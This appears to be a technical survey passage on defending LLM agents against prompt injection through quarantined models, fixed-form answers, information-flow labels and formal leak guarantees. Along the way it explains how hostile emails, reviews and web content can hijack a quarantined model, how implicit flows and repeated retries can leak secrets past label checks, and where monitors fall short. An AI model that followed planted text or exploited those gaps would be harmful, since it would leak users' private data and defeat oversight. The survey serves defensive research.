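| Create event | Basic | 1. `read_emails(3)` 2. `set_event("Friday", "3pm", Alice and Charlie)` | The emails, after call 1 |
| Create event | Variables, a quarantined model and a yes-or-no answer | 1. `read_emails(3)` 2. `query_llm("Is there a meeting request?", #read_emails_0, yes or no)` 3. `inspect(#query_llm_0)` 4. `query_llm("Extract the details", #read_emails_0)` 5. `set_event(#query_llm_1)` | One yes or no, after call 3 |

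Costa and colleagues consider a tool call safe if the model chose it using only trusted inputs. The basic planner breaks this rule in all three tasks because it has read the emails by the time it chooses its second call. Variables alone are enough to follow the rule when forwarding emails. Summarising requires a model to read the emails, and the planner would read them itself if it inspected the variable, so only the version with a quarantined model follows the rule. The rule covers only the choice of call, so the message still consists of untrusted text even when the planner follows it.

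The event task is data-dependent because the planner's next call depends on whether an email contains a meeting request. The planner sends a quarantined model a yes-or-no question about this. The answer goes into a variable, so the planner must inspect that variable before choosing its next call. It inspects only the answer because inspecting the emails would expose it to any instructions in them. The date, time and participants go straight from a variable into the calendar call, and the planner never reads them.

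Strictly, this still breaks the rule, because the answer depends on untrusted emails. Costa and colleagues suggest relaxing the rule here because a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an attack. As with a one-bit budget in *Trident*, a hostile email can choose between two continuations but cannot add a third. If it forces a "yes", the attacker gets a calendar event with details of their choosing, which they could probably have got by asking for a meeting. Forcing a "no" may be worse, since it could hide a genuine request from someone else.

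The answer can also come from a longer list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. Each extra option gives the planner more information, but it also gives the attacker another action to choose. The risk is higher if the list includes forwarding.

### Answers of fixed form in practice

Costa and colleagues did not test constrained decoding in the planner they evaluated, because few AgentDojo tasks needed it. Garby and colleagues note the same gap. In one published run, the user wanted a hotel in Paris booked if its rating was above 4. The planner asked the quarantined model whether it was, opened the answer, which was "true", and made the reservation. The software would not have stopped a hijacked quarantined model from returning a paragraph of instructions instead.

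Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built and tested agents that do enforce the form. Their planner can receive whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the developer has checked. It can receive several at once, but lists of answers are capped at a short length because a long series of numbers could spell out a message.

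One calendar agent negotiates meetings by email. A quarantined model reads the other person's emails and converts the times they suggest into slots from a fixed list. A planner compares those slots with the user's calendar. The description of the meeting stays in a variable until the software adds it to the event. Without this protection, attackers used malicious emails to extract private calendar details in 63% of conversations. With it, they extracted none, and the agent scheduled meetings about as successfully as before.

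The method worked less well for fixing software bugs. The quarantined model turns a bug report into a category, file numbers and line numbers. Another model, which never sees the report, writes three possible repair plans, and a quarantined judge returns only the number of the best one. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 98.9% to zero, but the share of bugs fixed also fell, from 68.3% to 45.0%. Bug reports often explain what the program should have done, and much of that explanation doesn't fit into numbers and categories. Choosing the right fields for this agent also took a lot of trial and error.

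Jacob and colleagues fix the fields in advance. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), the planner chooses a question and an answer type as it works. Software first replaces reviews, comments and other untrusted parts of a web page with labelled placeholders. To learn about a placeholder, the planner can ask a quarantined model whether an issue is critical, for example, and require a true-or-false answer. None of the injections in the paper's tests succeeded. The protection depends on the placeholders covering every untrusted part of the page, since the planner reads everything else.

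Some questions have no short answer. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, for example, the agent could not say what new feature an issue requested. Nikolić and colleagues therefore let the quarantined model return free text as a fallback, if the user approves it first. The agent then completed as many tasks as an unprotected one. However, the approved text enters the planner's context, so security on these tasks depends on the user recognising an attack.

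### Reading each document alone

In the event task, the quarantined model reads all three emails together, so one hostile email can distort the answer about the other two. The map-reduce pattern removes this problem by having a separate quarantined model read each document and combining the results in a final step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe it as a special case of the Dual LLM pattern. The name "map-reduce" comes from a method for dividing large computations among many machines.

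One example is an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. If the agent reads all the files in one context, one file could contain an instruction to collect other files and send them to an attacker, and the agent might follow it. With map-reduce, a model reads each file separately and returns only whether it is an invoice. An attacker could still get a malicious file counted as an invoice, which they could also do with a convincing invoice, but that file cannot affect how the agent treats any other file.

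The final step can be ordinary software that uses a calculation a few false inputs cannot greatly affect. It can also be a model with tools, provided that the model receives only answers of fixed form. In the invoice example, a model writes and sends the email, so it must not receive the files' contents. File names need the same care if outsiders can choose them.

Jacob and colleagues used the first kind of final step in a shopping agent. A quarantined model scores each product review from 0 to 10 for relevance and for how strongly it supports the product, and the planner receives the median scores and the number of reviews. A hidden instruction in one review can falsify that review's scores, but it barely changes the median when there are many reviews. Nikolić and colleagues apply the same reasoning to web pages, where an attacker would have to control a substantial share of the reviews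 to change the overall result reliably. This protection is weak when a product has only two reviews, and it doesn't stop someone from posting dozens of fake ones.

### When the quarantined model is misled

All of these designs assume that hostile text may take over the quarantined model. The usual objection is that this may be all an attacker needs. Costa and colleagues concede that in their second task, an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. The planner would still make the three calls in the table, in the right order and to the right person, but the recipient would learn nothing about the emails.

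Whether an attack counts as successful depends partly on the definition. AgentDojo's checks recorded 12 successful attacks against the variable-passing planner, but Costa and colleagues counted none of them as successes. For example, they exclude answers that recommend a place because of instructions in a hostile review, since no tool call has changed and no private data has leaked. A user who booked a bad hotel on that advice would probably still consider the attack successful.

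The false value can also determine what the agent acts on. Nikolić and colleagues consider a planner that must pick one project or issue from several written by strangers. The planner asks the quarantined model about each, and the attacker's entry makes the model identify it as the right one. The planner then carries out a legitimate action on the wrong item. Nikolić and colleagues suggest checking all the candidates and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering, but this would help only when the genuine item also matches.

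Private data is at risk if it reaches the quarantined model along with hostile text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an email assistant whose quarantined model drafts a reply. The model has no tools, but it has whatever data the planner gave it for the draft. A hostile email could make the model hide some of that data in the reply, or add instructions aimed at the recipient's own assistant. The planner would send the draft without reading it. Dongol proves that a plain Dual LLM agent can leak private notes in this way. A planner can reduce the risk by giving the quarantined model only what each question requires, but it must still include any private emails that the reply draws on.

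Checking the quarantined model's output with another model makes such attacks harder but does not rule them out. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried this on their screen-operating agent in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, and also compared the screen with the page's underlying code. They expect any defence against false readings of the screen to be probabilistic, because the meaning of a click depends on what is on the screen.

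For agents with ordinary tools, Costa and colleagues mention a stricter option that requires the arguments of a call to be trusted, as well as the decision to make it. This would block the empty summary, but it would also block every accurate summary of a stranger's email, because its text comes from an untrusted source.

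## Labels that decide which tool calls are allowed

Software can enforce a rule about trusted arguments only if it has a record, at each call, of where every piece of text came from. Information-flow control keeps this record by attaching labels to data, carrying them over to whatever the agent derives from that data, and checking them before a tool runs. Dorothy Denning published a lattice model of secure information flow in 1976, and in FIDES Costa and colleagues apply the same mathematics to an agent's context.

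### Labels and how they combine

A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data. In the simplest version, it has two values, public and secret. An integrity label records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and in the simplest version its values are trusted and untrusted.

These values have an order. ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means ℓ₂ is at least as restrictive as ℓ₁, so public ⊑ secret and trusted ⊑ untrusted. Data can safely move up the order, for example when someone copies a public figure into a secret report. Moving data down, such as by publishing that report, requires a deliberate decision.

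When an agent derives something from two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Anything derived from a public and a secret document is therefore secret, and anything derived from a trusted and an untrusted document is untrusted.

A confidentiality label can also be a set of people. Suppose A, B and C may read one document, while B, C and D may read another. A summary of both could reveal something from either, so only people who may read both should see it:

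{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The label {B} would also be safe, but it would exclude C for no reason. Removing readers from a label makes it more restrictive, so S ⊑ R holds when everyone in R is also in S.

An integrity label can also be a set, containing the people who may have written the data. The join of two such labels is their union, because anyone who can change one of two documents could have influenced a summary of both. If A, B and C can write to one document and B, C and D to the other, the summary's label is {A, B, C, D}.

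An agent needs labels for both trust and privacy, so each piece of data gets one of each, and the software combines the two kinds separately. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an attack on coding assistants in which an outsider opens an issue in a public project on GitHub, a site for hosting code, and asks for information from a private project. The issue is untrusted and public, while the private project's files are trusted and private. Once an agent has read both, its context is untrusted and private, and a policy can forbid it to post in public in that state. An agent that works only on public projects, or only on private ones, never reaches that state and can finish without interruption.

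### Why permission to read is not enough

Access control, the usual protection for files and mailboxes, determines who may open them. Once a program has legitimately opened a document, access control doesn't limit where the contents go, but information-flow control still applies.

In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in an inbox. One email, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Alex is allowed to open both emails and to write to Marco, so access checks at both steps pass. The agent could still put Priya's figures in its reply to Marco.

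If the agent reads both emails before writing a reply, the reply's label permits only readers allowed to see both: {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The agent therefore cannot send the reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in, the permitted readers would be Alex and Marco, and the agent could send the reply automatically. The labels catch this mistake even though no attacker is involved.

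### How a label passes through a model

Software that adds two numbers has an obvious rule for labelling the result. A language model does not, since any word in its context may have influenced any word of its output. Costa and colleagues therefore take the cautious course and give the output the join of everything the model received. Adding labels to the planning loop changes it as follows, in simplified notation:

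```
labelled_loop(state, datastore, message):
1   state, action = planner(state, message)
2   if action is Query(history, tools):
        output = model(history, tools)
        label of output = label of history ⊔ label of tools
        labelled_loop(state, datastore, output)
3   if action is MakeCall(tool, arguments):
        if the call breaks the policy: stop
        datastore, result = tool(datastore, arguments)
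        label of result = label of the choice of tool
                          ⊔ labels of the arguments
                          ⊔ labels of the data the tool may read
        give the same label to any data the tool may write
        labelled_loop(state, datastore, result)
4   if action is Finish(response):
        return response with its label
```

The label of the history is the join of the labels of all its messages. A join is never less restrictive than its parts, so adding a message can raise the history's label but not lower it. If a basic planner reads ten trusted emails and one from a stranger, its context becomes untrusted and stays untrusted for the rest of the run. Every later choice of tool gets the same label, even if the stranger's email has nothing to do with that choice. Security engineers call this taint. It can outlast the conversation, because a file that the agent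 writes after reading the stranger's email is also untrusted, and so is the context of any planner that later reads the file.

This caution produces false alarms, because most of what a model reads has little effect on a particular output. Costa and colleagues mention a more permissive method, by Siddiqui and others, that looks for the messages that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those alone. The new response needs only those messages' labels. FIDES could use this method, but the published version keeps the simple rule and reduces taint by controlling what enters the context.

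### Hiding only what would raise the label

FIDES compares labels to decide which parts of a result to hide in variables. It hides a part only if adding it to the context would make the context's label more restrictive.

The comparison goes through structured data level by level. A mailbox search, for example, returns a list of emails, each with fields such as sender, time and body. The body is untrusted because its author could have written anything. The time may come from the mail system, and a mail server can authenticate the sender's address, so both could be trusted. The planner would then see each email's sender and time, with a variable name in place of the body.

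Whether FIDES hides a piece of data depends on the state of the context as well as on the data itself. If the planner has already opened an untrusted variable, more untrusted text cannot raise the context's label, so hiding that text has no benefit for later checks. In Prudentia, an extension of FIDES by Kolluri and colleagues, the software therefore opens all the other variables when the planner opens one without endorsement.

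The algorithm covers both confidentiality and integrity, and could hide a secret from a planner whose context is still public. But in their tests, Costa and colleagues created variables only for untrusted data and relied on the checks on tool calls to protect confidentiality.

Hiding also makes a call's labels more precise. A basic planner writes a call and all its arguments in one model output, so they share one label. In FIDES, the choice of tool can be trusted while an argument taken from a variable keeps its own, more restrictive label. A policy can then treat the tool choice and the argument differently.

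### Two policies

Kolluri and colleagues name two policies, taken from the earlier work on FIDES, that they consider sufficient for most tool calls in practice.

- **Trusted action** allows a call if the planner decided on it in a trusted context. The designer can require particular arguments to be trusted as well.
- **Permitted flow** allows a call that sends data out if every recipient may read that data. If S is the set of people who may read it and R is the set of recipients, the condition is S ⊑ R, which here means that R is a subset of S.

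Under permitted flow, an attacker may still use prompt injection to make the agent send a message, but only to people who were already entitled to its contents. Trusted action prevents the attacker's text from causing the call at all, but does not limit who receives the data.

A tool that only looks something up and has no outside effect doesn't have to satisfy either the trusted-action or the permitted-flow policy. Tools with serious effects need a trusted action. For tools that send data, Kolluri and colleagues accept either policy. Always requiring a permitted flow would prevent users from ever sharing something with a new person, and always requiring a trusted action would stop an agent from replying to an email it had read.

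The AgentDojo tests of FIDES used much the same division. Costa and colleagues let the agent send emails and create calendar events if either policy held. Deleting an email, sending money or changing a password required a trusted action, and adding participants to an existing calendar event required both policies. They also made permitted flow stricter by rejecting any message that contained an untrusted link, because such a link could leak data.

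### The Project X summary

Suppose the search for Project X emails returns three messages. The software infers the readers of each from the addresses on it. The user, the manager and Ana may read the first, the user and the manager the second, and the user and Ben the third. A summary of all three therefore has these readers:

{user, manager, Ana} ∩ {user, manager} ∩ {user, Ben} = {user}

Only the user is permitted to read the summary, so sending it to the manager is not a permitted flow. Whether the agent may still send it depends on where the planner made the decision to send it. All three bodies are untrusted.

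| What the planner has read | Recipient | Trusted action? | Permitted flow? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the request; the emails are in variables and a quarantined model writes the summary | Manager | Yes | No, because of Ben's email | Allowed |
| All three emails | Manager | No | No, because of Ben's email | Blocked |
| The first two emails, with the third left out | Manager | No | Yes | Allowed |
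| The first two emails, with the third left out | An outsider | No | No | Blocked |

In the first row, the agent gives the manager information from an email the manager was not entitled to read. This is declassification, the deliberate release of confidential data to someone its label excludes. The decision counts as the user's because the user asked for the summary to go to the manager, and the planner had read nothing else that could have suggested it. If a system permits such releases only in a trusted context, attackers cannot trigger them with planted text, a property researchers call robust declassification.

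In the second row, the emails may have influenced the planner. The request was the same, and the planner may be doing what the user wanted. But the software cannot tell whether the planner is doing that or following an instruction in Ben's email, so it blocks the message or asks the user. The last row is the original attack on the Project X task, and it fails under both policies.

Costa and colleagues assume that a release from a trusted context is intentional, which is reasonable but not always true. The user may have forgotten that Ben's email mentioned Project X. The model may also pick the wrong manager, and the rule would allow that message because no untrusted text caused the error. Requiring both policies would block that message if the wrong manager was not among the summary's readers, but it would also block the correct message in the first row.

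Microsoft gives a similar rule for posting in Teams, its chat software. The policy allows the post if the context is trusted. If not, the software looks up the channel's current members and allows the post if all of them may read the content. Otherwise it asks the user and identifies the people who would gain access.

### Whether to check the arguments too

The first row of the table depends on whether the policy checks the arguments of a call as well as the call itself. Costa and colleagues define their policy for consequential actions to check both, which would block the summary, but in their tests they checked only the label of the call.

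That version does not stop a hostile invoice from supplying the attacker's account number, because the planner decided to pay before reading the invoice. A compromise is to set different rules for arguments depending on what they control. For a message, Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text. A similar policy for payments would require a trusted account number but could allow an untrusted reference line.

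In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues that even this division can be too coarse. In one example, an agent reads the log of an automated software test. The agent may legitimately use the log to learn which file failed, but the log's text should not determine which tool the agent calls, mark a change as approved or cause the agent to repeat an action. Santos-Grueiro calls it "authority laundering" when text that should serve only as evidence gains this kind of power.

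The proposed system, CXI, therefore checks three things separately before an action runs:

- Each protected argument, such as a file path or a recipient, needs authority for that argument in particular. A path taken from the log can fill the file path but nothing else.
- Content that the receiving software will interpret, such as a code change or a database command, needs approval for its exact effect.
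- The call itself needs permission to happen, including when and how many times.

The second check matters because "the body of the message" is harmless only if nothing acts on it. That is mostly true of an email, which informs a reader, but the text of a shell command is executed. Even a quotation in a comment can become dangerous if another agent reads it later, so CXI treats it as untrusted again when that happens.

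In 400 coding episodes, CXI let through no action that lacked one of the three kinds of authority. The agent completed the task safely in 231 of them. In 73 the software could not parse the model's output, in 61 the proposed change had no authorisation, and in 35 the agent ran an authorised action without completing the task. The result depends on the programs that approve effects. CXI guarantees that the action that runs is the one they approved, but Santos-Grueiro leaves open whether they approve the right actions.

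### Exceptions and how much they let through

Labels only become more restrictive as data combines, so an agent without exceptions would soon be able to do very little. Declassification is the exception for confidentiality, and endorsement is the exception for integrity. Endorsement can come from a person or from software that checks the data. For example, CXI can accept a file path from a log after trusted code has put the path in a standard form and validated it for its one destination. Santos-Grueiro calls this declassification, but this report calls it endorsement because it changes what the system trusts rather than who may read the data.

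Kolluri and colleagues let their planner ask the user for endorsement but left out an equivalent request for declassification. Whether data should be released usually depends on who will receive it and why, and the user can judge that better from a particular call than from a general request to lower a label.

FIDES can also base an exception on the form of the data. Its extended labels include a data type alongside integrity and confidentiality, and the types have an order of their own:

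Boolean ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

The order reflects how much information a value can carry. An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits, so a Boolean (true or false) carries at most one bit and a choice among eight options at most three. Free text has no fixed limit. A policy can therefore accept an untrusted Boolean as grounds for a consequential action while rejecting untrusted text. The same reasoning applies to secrets, since a yes or no about a confidential document reveals much less than a paragraph from it.

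The limit applies to each answer separately, so the bits add up across questions. Asking k questions with n possible answers each can reveal up to k × log₂ n bits to the planner. Three questions with eight possible answers each can reveal nine bits, enough to select one of 512 outcomes. Fourteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish 16,384 cases, enough to identify any of the 10,000 four-digit codes.

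A type label does not track this count. The join of two Booleans is also Boolean, so the label is the same after fourteen answers as after one. A limit on the whole run needs a separate counter, such as the budgets in *Trident*. The number of bits also does not measure harm, since one bit can decide whether the agent makes a large payment.

### Who assigns the labels

These decisions depend on the labels that data has when it arrives. Costa and colleagues assume that the data already has labels or that software can infer them. For email, they treat the sender and recipients as the permitted readers. If someone has since forwarded the message to others, this label is too strict, and the system may block a tool call or ask the user a question unnecessarily.

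Errors in the other direction are worse. If the software labels a stranger's text as trusted, reading it does not taint the planner, and every later check treats the resulting decisions as the user's own. If it labels a secret as public, the permitted-flow policy allows the agent to send it to anyone. FIDES normally labels the user's own request trusted and public, so a confidential paragraph pasted into the request is unprotected unless the user changes that label.

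Several parties can supply the labels. Microsoft worked with GitHub so that GitHub's server attaches them. The server marks files and issues from public projects as untrusted and public, and those from private projects as trusted and private. This rule is simple and usually sensible, but it would fail if an employee copied an outsider's bug report into a private project, because the server would then label the outsider's words as trusted.

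Microsoft has released a gateway that sits between the agent and the service and adds labels when the service supplies none. For each tool, a developer writes a function that computes the labels of the results and either writes a policy or selects a standard one. A rougher method uses the tool's existing description, treating the output of any tool that reaches the open internet as untrusted and the output of any tool that requires a login as private.

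The system can also run a document through a prompt injection detector and relabel it as trusted if the detector finds nothing. This gives the agent more freedom, but the guarantee depends on the detector, which can miss an attack. Costa and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on such steps.

In their own tests, they marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, so no attack could arrive under a trusted label. The tests therefore measure how well the checks work when the labels cover every attack. A company labelling its own data doesn't have a list of where attacks will appear.

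### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

The version of FIDES that Microsoft released in May 2026 is an experimental feature, available from version 1.3.0 of the framework's core package. According to the documentation, it supports only Python, and a .NET version is planned.

The framework labels each item of content that enters the agent's context for integrity and confidentiality. Integrity is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality levels are public, private and user identity, which covers personal data and credentials. A developer can label each item that a tool returns or set one integrity label for the whole tool. When items are combined, the result takes the most restrictive label of each kind.

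Tools that act on data have two settings. The first blocks the tool from running in an untrusted context, much like the trusted action policy. The second caps how confidential the context may be when the tool runs. This cap is cruder than permitted flow because it applies to the tool regardless of who the recipients are. If the Project X emails put an agent's context at the private level, the agent could not use an email tool capped at public to send the summary to anyone. If the cap were private, it could send the summary to anyone, including an outsider, unless the first setting blocked the tool. The cap also has no exception for a trusted context, so a deliberate release needs a person's approval.

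Microsoft documents these defaults:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding untrusted results | On | The planner sees a variable name in place of the text |
| Integrity of unlabelled tool output | Untrusted | A forgotten label leads to more blocking |
| Confidentiality of unlabelled tool output | Public | A forgotten label leaves private data unprotected |
| Enforcement of policies | On | Turning it off keeps the labels but blocks nothing, which is useful for a trial |
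| Response to a violation | Block | The developer can choose to ask a person instead |
| Log of blocked calls | On | Developers can review what the checks stopped |
| Quarantined model | None | Queries return placeholder text until the developer supplies a model |

Microsoft's two accounts disagree about the second row, the default for an unlabelled tool. The May announcement gives it as trusted and public and invites opinions on a stricter default, while the documentation gives it as untrusted and public. The documentation calls its default secure, which is fair for integrity. But under either default, if a developer forgets to label a tool that reads private files, the files' contents are labelled public, and the confidentiality cap will not stop the agent from publishing them.

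Microsoft lists the dependence on developers' labels as one of four limits. Another is that taint persists, so once the planner reads one untrusted issue, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the taint. Each approval request covers a single tool call and gives the user only a limited explanation of what triggered the request. Finally, the quarantined model answers one question at a time and cannot hold a longer exchange.

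Later versions addressed some less obvious ways a label or check could fail. According to Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Microsoft's notes, version 1.25 in early November began refusing calls when a tool's policy was invalid and filling in hidden values only after the policy had approved the call. Version 1.26, a week later, let applications label text that enters the context from sources such as stored memories, and began treating old messages cautiously if they returned to a conversation without labels.

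On 17 November, someone uploaded two unauthorised versions of the framework's Python package, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, to the public package index. Both contained code that steals credentials. Microsoft (2026) announced on 25 November that the index had removed them and that the framework's code repository would stay offline until the company was confident it was safe. Labels don't protect against such code, because it runs as part of the software that is supposed to check them.

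## What can be guaranteed about leaks

A proof that an agent is secure needs an exact definition of what outsiders cannot learn, even if every label is correct and the software checks every call. Noninterference, explicit secrecy and relative security are three such definitions. An ordinary agent can satisfy one and fail another, so a claim that a design is "provably secure" means little until its author says which one the proof establishes.

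### Noninterference

A leak involves at least two runs of an agent, because an observer learns something only if the agent would have behaved differently with different private data. Dongol describes a run tr by three lists. Sec(tr) holds the private values the agent reads, Act(tr) holds what the attacker supplies, such as the text of an email, and Obs(tr) holds what the attacker sees, such as a reply. Two runs leak a pair of secrets (σ₁, σ₂) if the attacker supplies the same thing in both but sees something different:

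leak(tr₁, tr₂, σ₁, σ₂) means Sec(tr₁) = σ₁, Sec(tr₂) = σ₂, Act(tr₁) = Act(tr₂) and Obs(tr₁) ≠ Obs(tr₂)

An agent satisfies noninterference if it has no leaks at all. For every pair of runs:

Act(tr₁) = Act(tr₂) ⇒ Obs(tr₁) = Obs(tr₂)

The response an attacker receives must not depend on the user's private data, whatever the attacker sends. This rules out any influence, including copying a secret, summarising it, or using it to choose the agent's actions.

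Noninterference is too strict for many useful agents. Dongol's example is a calendar assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the user's availability, whoever sends them. If an attacker sends a request and the user is free on Tuesday in one run but busy in another, the attacker receives two different replies, so the assistant violates noninterference by doing what the user set it up to do. Costa and colleagues similarly conclude that, for tools in general, enforcing noninterference would come close to forbidding any call that writes public data after a call that may have read secrets.

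The traditional remedy is a declassification policy, which lists what the agent may release. Dongol objects that someone has to write one for each task, and that it doesn't describe what planted text adds to that release. A rule that counts a breach whenever the model follows planted text would not work either. If an attacker's email tells the assistant to send the user's availability, the attacker learns only what a genuine meeting request would have revealed.

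Noninterference can still be useful as a property of the language in which agents are written. Garby and colleagues designed such a language, LLMbda, and proved a form of noninterference for every program in it, including agents that generate and run code. The calendar assistant would still need an explicit exception in its program to send its reply, because the reply would have a secret label and a mail tool that accepted only public text would reject it. A reviewer can find such exceptions in the program, whereas with looser tracking it may be hard to tell an intended release from a mistake.

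The theorem also allows for two complications. Language models are random, so it compares probability distributions instead of single results, and a secret may influence whether a program finishes. Take two starting states that differ only in their secrets. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the program never finishes from each, and let Δ be the statistical distance between the public results. Then:

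Δ ≤ (p₁ + p₂) / 2

For a program that always finishes, the right-hand side is zero and an observer of the results learns nothing.

### Explicit secrecy

FIDES enforces a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which covers only explicit flows, meaning data that the agent copies or transforms into an output. Costa and colleagues define it by holding the agent's path fixed and varying the data. A function g summarises everything that one path does to the datastore. Two datastores are low-equivalent, written d₁ =ʟ d₂, if they contain the same public data. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, whenever a run from d₁ takes the path that g summarises:

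g(d₁) =ʟ g(d₂) for every d₂ with d₁ =ʟ d₂

Suppose a path copies a private file into a public folder. Changing the file changes the folder's contents, so the agent fails. If the path instead writes a fixed sentence into the folder, the public data is the same whatever the private file contains, and the agent passes.

The definition leaves out what an observer learns from the path the agent took, from timing, and from the length of network packets. It also treats the language model as deterministic. Costa and colleagues defend the definition as a practical compromise that earlier systems had already adopted, including web browsers and TaintDroid, which tracks private data on phones.

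The calendar assistant also fails explicit secrecy, because its reply contains private data. A FIDES policy can permit the reply if the planner's context was trusted when it decided to send it, but this is an exception to explicit secrecy.

### Information in the choice of message

Consider a plan that ends like this:

```
if the user's private notes say the project is late:
    send "Let's talk on Monday"
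else:
    send "Let's talk next week"
```

The planner wrote both messages before the agent read the notes. Neither message contains any text from the notes, so both are labeled public and pass the label check. But a recipient who knows the plan can tell from the message whether the project is late. This is an implicit flow, in which the agent's choice of action reveals the information.

The plan fails noninterference because different notes lead to different messages. It satisfies explicit secrecy because the agent always sends the Monday message on the first path and the other message on the second, whatever else the notes contain.

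Labels on data miss this flow because they spread when data is copied, and here the agent has copied nothing. To catch it, the software must also keep a label for the current point in the program, called the program-counter label. Inside a branch, this label includes the label of the condition. Both messages above would then count as secret, and the software could refuse to send either.

FIDES covers part of the gap by treating the planner's context as secret once the planner reads the notes itself, which makes either message secret too. The sequence of calls can still reveal something, such as whether the agent made a particular call.

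Even a label on the branch is not enough if the software applies it only to steps that run. Garby and colleagues found this weakness in CaMeL, a system whose planner writes its plan as a program, and traced it to an example that computer scientists have known since the 1970s. Two public flags, A and B, start as true. Step 1 sets A to false if a secret is true. Step 2 sets B to false if A is true.

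| | Secret is true | Secret is false |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | A becomes false, and its label becomes secret | Skipped; A stays true and public |
| Step 2 | Skipped; B stays true and public | B becomes false and stays public |
| Final value of B | True, with a public label | False, with a public label |

B ends up equal to the secret and labeled public whether the secret is true or false. When the secret is true, the software doesn't relabel B, because it skips the only step that would have changed B.

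LLMbda avoids this by stopping a run when a branch that depends on a secret is about to change something public, which in an agent is often the conversation with the model. A program cannot add a message to a public conversation based on whether a secret is true, because the model's later answers would show whether the message was there.

Stopping also reveals a little, because an observer may notice that the run ended early. Most guarantees allow one such bit per run, but repeated runs can leak more. CaMeL retries failed plans in a loop outside the part of the software that tracks labels, and Garby and colleagues point out that enough retries could release a whole secret one bit at a time. Their own agent, Randori, repairs its plan in a practice phase with artificial data and only then runs it on the real data.

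In 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks, Randori resisted all but two attacks. The theorem does not rule out such failures, because Randori's plans may endorse untrusted data. For agents that do this, the theorem guarantees only the confidentiality of secrets, not the integrity of actions.

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, tested how well software traces untrusted content to sensitive tool calls through both explicit and implicit flows. They built 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks and compared their tool, NeuroTaint, with a baseline modelled on FIDES. For all flows combined, the baseline had an F1 score of 0.522 and NeuroTaint 0.928. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both missed flows and false alarms lower it. To find implicit flows, NeuroTaint removes or alters the suspect content and checks whether the agent would still have made the call. It examines logs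 afterwards, so it can report leaks but can't prevent them.

The baseline's low score is probably better evidence about the baseline than about FIDES itself. The baseline looks for known paths from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool. In one case it missed, a search result changes which tool the agent calls. A FIDES planner that had read that result would have an untrusted context, so its next choice of tool would also be untrusted.

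### Comparing an agent with one that ignores planted text

Dongol's relative security uses the plan itself as the release policy. It is the basis of PlanTERS, a framework for plan-first agents. Each agent runs under a monitor, software that allows or denies every tool call and every untrusted read. The comparison has four steps:

1. Take the real agent, whose model may follow instructions in the content it reads.
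2. Define a reference agent with the same plan and the same monitor, but with a model that never follows untrusted content.
3. Take any two runs of the real agent that leak a pair of secrets.
4. Look for two runs of the reference agent that leak the same pair, starting from the same memory and trusted inputs as the real runs.

If the runs in step 4 exist, the plan already allowed an outsider to tell those secrets apart. If they do not, the leak counts against the agent. In symbols, for every pair of runs tr₁ and tr₂ of the real agent:

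leak(tr₁, tr₂, σ₁, σ₂) ⇒ there are reference runs r₁ and r₂ with leak(r₁, r₂, σ₁, σ₂)

The idea comes from research on processors. To save time, a processor may run instructions before it knows whether it needs them, and the Spectre and Meltdown attacks used this to read private data. Researchers compared such a processor with one that runs everything in order, and counted only the leaks that running ahead added.

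The calendar assistant passes because the attacker's input in step 4 may differ from the input in step 3. The real agent might send the user's availability after an email that is not a meeting request. The reference agent would ignore that email, but it would send the same availability after a genuine request. If the assistant also holds a password reset code, and the real agent might add that code to its reply, then the real agent fails, because no email could make the reference agent send the code.

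An agent can satisfy relative security and still exceed its instructions, for example by sending the user's availability to someone who never asked for a meeting. Relative security also doesn't cover an agent that an attacker tricks into making a payment, because it concerns only leaks.

The definition can also be too permissive about leaks. For example, a plan might read an attacker's guess and reply only whether it matches a secret, while the real agent also sends the secret itself. For any two secrets, some guess would tell them apart, so the reference agent has a matching leak and the real agent passes, even though its reply reveals the whole secret instead of a single bit. Dongol therefore defines a stricter, uniform version, which the real agent in this example fails because the reference agent's input must depend only on what the attacker sent, not on the secrets.

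### When to revoke the tools

The main positive result concerns a fence, a monitor that takes tools away from the agent once it reads untrusted content. In the simplest case, Alice asks for a summary of an email. The plan looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her the summary, without sending anything out. But the agent also has a tool for fetching web pages, and the address it requests can reveal the account number to the site's owner. The reference agent never fetches a page, so only the real agent has this leak. If the monitor revokes the fetching tool when the agent reads the email, the request fails and the agent passes.

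The fence theorem extends this to every plan. It has these conditions:

- At the first untrusted read, the monitor revokes every tool that untrusted text could make the model call.
- No later trusted input gives those tools back.
- Each time the model follows untrusted text, it adds one call and does nothing else.
- When the model follows untrusted text depends on neither the private data nor the monitor's answers.
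- The attacker cannot see a denied call.

Any plan is then relatively secure for runs that end, against an attacker who sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing. The extra calls may contain anything in the agent's memory, including secrets.

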